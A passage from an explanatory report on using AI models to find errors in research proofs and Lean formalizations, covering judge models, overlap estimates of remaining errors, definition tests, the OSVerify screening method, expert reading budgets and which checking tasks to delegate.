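Another way to save time is to have a second model examine each objection before a person does. *To Err Is Human* used one GPT-5 call to look for mistakes in published papers and another to try to remove the false alarms.

Nie and colleagues give evidence that judging an objection is easier than judging a proof. They scored how well gpt-oss-120b separated good from bad, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole research-level proofs and 0.90 when judging whether a proposed error was serious enough to invalidate the proof. The comparison is not exact, because the items differ and GPT-6 Astra supplied the correct answers for the proposed errors, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between two models.

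A judge can also discard a real error by calling it minor. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for solving open problems. Its critic accepted a flawed solution that relied on a technical claim the cited references did not prove. When the researchers later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. In the group's process, a judgment like this would discard an error that had already been found. The seeded test should therefore include the second model, and the group should use that model to rank objections rather than delete them.

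The judge should start in a fresh conversation with the definitions, the proof and the objection, but not the discussion that produced them. On another problem in the same project, a critic that had seen earlier rounds accepted versions of an incomplete proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected them all.

### Overlap between reviewers

A group can also apply the earlier overlap estimate to two reviewers of its own proofs. If one finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the reviewers have found 14 different errors, so about one is left.

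Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish, and Lincoln devised it again in 1930 to count waterfowl, according to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012). Software engineers later used it for program defects, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. That paper uses a common variant, Chapman's formula, which gives 14.9 here.

Webster and Kemp show that the usual formulas often underestimate the total number of errors. If two independent reviewers find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, and every possible total is equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian calculation gives an average total of 16.5. Even if there were 20 errors, reviewers who found 12 and 10 would share at least 8 about 8% of the time. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four reviewers as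 the minimum for a suitable estimate. A group can combine the findings from several papers to get larger counts.

Someone has to remove the false alarms before the total is estimated. If each reviewer's list also contained five false alarms that the other's did not, the estimate would rise from 15 errors to about 32 (17 × 15 / 8).

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 seeded errors. A Claude model found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. From these counts, the overlap formula estimates 102 errors in total, or 17 more than the 85 the two models had found, but 65 actually remained. A group using the formula should keep looking if it suggests that many errors remain, but shouldn't stop just because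 the estimate is low.

### Reviewers from different developers

Models from different companies miss partly different errors. In Song's experiment, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, and the difference between 52% and 57% could be due to chance. The benefit may therefore come mainly from adding a stronger reviewer. A program matched the reviews to the seeded errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

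Other tests found that models often make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues report that GPT, Claude and Grok judges all erred on the same item 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In their larger set of six strong models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, however, found higher correlations between models from the same company. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. None of these studies tested proofs in new formalisms.

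Changing the checking method may help more than switching to another company's model. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that rewrites an argument step by step with two judges that assess it as a whole. The checker and the judges were about equally precise but made mostly different mistakes, and the checker and a judge never both failed on the same problem. A group could ask one reviewer to look for counterexamples and another to compare each step with the definitions. Both reviewers will still make the same mistake if the prompt misstates a definition.

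The group should also read the objections that a model doesn't call serious. Song's outside reviewers labeled 70% of the real errors they found as major or critical, but they gave the same labels to 55% of their false alarms.

### Tests for definitions

A group that formalizes its theory in Lean also has to check the definitions. It can list values that each definition should give, statements that should be false under it, and lemmas that should hold. Suppose a model has defined the lower expectation for the coin of unknown bias. The table shows how the correct definition and three wrong ones perform on five tests. Two of the wrong ones are the earlier versions with "for some p" in place of "for all p", and the third is the ordinary expectation for a fair coin.

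| Test | Correct | "For some p", with "if" | "For some p", with "and" | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) has value 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| (6, 5) has value 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Some sum does not split | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| E_C[f+g] ≥ E_C[f] + E_C[g] | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| E_C[f+c] = E_C[f] + c | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last two tests are standard lemmas about lower expectations, but the fair-coin version passes both. A group that tested only those lemmas could end up with the familiar concept under the new name. The first and third tests are enough to rule out all three wrong versions.

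In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a way to tell when a list of tests is complete. For each theorem, they write simpler theorems, called shadows, that follow from it and together imply it. A model's formal version of the theorem passes if Lean verifies that it implies every shadow and that the shadows together imply it.

For the coin, three facts do this job. Write x for the payoff on heads and y for the payoff on tails.

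1. The lower expectation is at most x.
2. It is at most y.
3. It is at least v for every number v that is at most both x and y.

The first two facts imply that the value is at most the smaller payoff. Setting v to the smaller payoff in the third fact shows that the value is also at least that much. So only the correct definition passes all three tests.

On graduate and research-level theorems, this method agreed with expert judgments 98.8% of the time. Only about 18% of the formal versions that compiled were correct. A panel of three model judges accepted only 9% of the correct versions. Building the tests took about ten minutes per problem, and a model's first draft of them was complete for 85% of the problems. However, Han and colleagues started from formal statements that mathematicians had already checked. A new theory has no such reference, so its authors have to decide which lemmas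 capture what they mean.

Another check is to have two people or models formalize the same written definition separately. One might define the lower expectation as the greatest lower bound of the possible expectations, and the other as min(x, y). A Lean proof that the two definitions always agree would rule out a mistake in only one of them. If they disagree on some payoff, either at least one contains a mistake or the written definition is ambiguous.

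Both versions can still contain the same misunderstanding. The method also takes a lot of work when a theory has hundreds of definitions, so the group should start with the new ones that its main theorem uses. For the rest, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend automatic checks first, then a review by a model, with people filtering the flagged problems. The group can also run an adversarial audit, like the one for the LeBrun–Salamon proof, to look for faults that the planned tests don't cover.

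### One-sided verification

Nie and colleagues address the case in which a model has written many candidate proofs, few of them valid, and an expert cannot read them all. They want to reject as many flawed proofs as possible without losing more than a small share of the valid ones. Their method, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof in two and may split each part again.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always in view.
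3. A model then judges each proposed error 16 times as substantial, minor or not real.
4. The proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes for any one error. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.
5. An expert reads every proof that passes.

Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that it would reject at most one of 100 proofs already known to be valid. This gives 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% on similar proofs. In a test on contest problems, OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and caught 45 of 58 flawed ones.

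The guarantee limits only false alarms, which the paper calls "false negatives", and not missed errors, so an expert must read every proof that passes. A 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 45 valid proofs, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. For a 10% limit, 22 are enough. A new formalism may not have that many, and proofs from another field would not support the same guarantee.

The saving depends on how many candidates are flawed. With s, d and a as before for the share of flawed proofs, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, the average number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one is:

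reads per valid proof = 1 + s(1 − d) / ((1 − s)(1 − a))

Suppose 90% of the candidates are flawed. Without screening, the expert reads ten proofs for each valid one. On research-level proofs, with false alarms limited to 5%, OSVerify caught 58% of the flawed ones and ordinary voting caught 36%. At those rates, the expert would read about five proofs for each valid one with OSVerify and seven with voting. The real reduction may be smaller, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same proofs on which they compared the methods.

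With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes that experts confirmed in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, though the main conclusions held after revision. It also found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Nie and colleagues do not say how many mistaken objections the experts had to discard in these cases.

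### How many proofs an expert must read

A group checking its own drafts may want to accept some proofs that no expert has read. In the earlier batch of 100 proofs, 30 of which were flawed, the referee that caught 80% of the flawed proofs passed 62 proofs, including 6 flawed ones. If it caught 95% with the same false-alarm rate of 20%, it would pass about 58, of which 1.5 would be flawed on average. The table shows how many of the passed proofs an expert must read to reduce the expected share of flawed proofs among those accepted to a given target. It assumes that the expert picks proofs at random, makes no mistakes and removes any flawed ones.

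| Target share of flawed proofs | Referee catches 80% | Referee catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 0 |
| 2% | 51 | 14 |
| 1% | 57 | 36 |

With the weaker referee, the expert has to read most of the proofs anyway. Improving the referee saves far more time than slightly loosening the target.

These numbers assume that the group knows the detection rate. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of a large collection of accepted proofs are flawed, an expert would have to read 59 chosen at random and find no errors. The expert would have to read 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%, and few small groups have that many proofs. The group can instead use the seeded test to estimate the share indirectly. If the model finds all 60 seeded errors, the group can take 95% as a cautious detection rate, which implies that about 2.6% of accepted proofs are flawed. This holds only if real errors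 are no harder to find than the seeded ones and about 30% of the drafts are flawed.

The acceptable risk of error depends on what a mistake would cost. *DATUM* (2026), which evaluates checkers of spatial reasoning, compares several combinations of review cost and loss from an accepted error. If a review costs $4 and an error costs $40, a proof is worth reading when the chance that it is flawed exceeds 10%. If a review costs $100 and an error costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 1%. An expert should therefore start with the lemmas that many later results use, rather than choose at random.

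### What to delegate

The table gives reasonable limits for a small group working with new definitions. The group should repeat the seeded test when it changes the model, the prompt or a basic definition.

| Task | Delegate to a model? | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for counterexamples | Yes | Recalculate each one from the paper's definitions |
| Find errors in a draft | Yes, as leads to follow up | Require a counterexample, or the exact step and the definition it violates; use seeded errors to estimate what the model misses |
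| Sift many machine-written proofs | Yes | Set the threshold on valid proofs; have an expert read every proof that passes |
| Write Lean proofs of statements that people have checked | Yes | Run the kernel and a separate checker; look for "sorry" and added axioms |
| Translate definitions and theorems into Lean | First draft only | Test examples, non-examples and expected lemmas; compare a second formalization; have a person read the new definitions |
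| Write a program's specification | First draft only | Test outputs that it should accept and outputs that it should reject; have a person read it |
| Approve a proof that later work will rely on | Not on the model's word alone | Get a complete Lean proof of a statement that people have checked, or have an expert read the argument |
| Choose the definitions of a new theory | No | Use the model for suggestions and test cases; leave the choice to the researchers |
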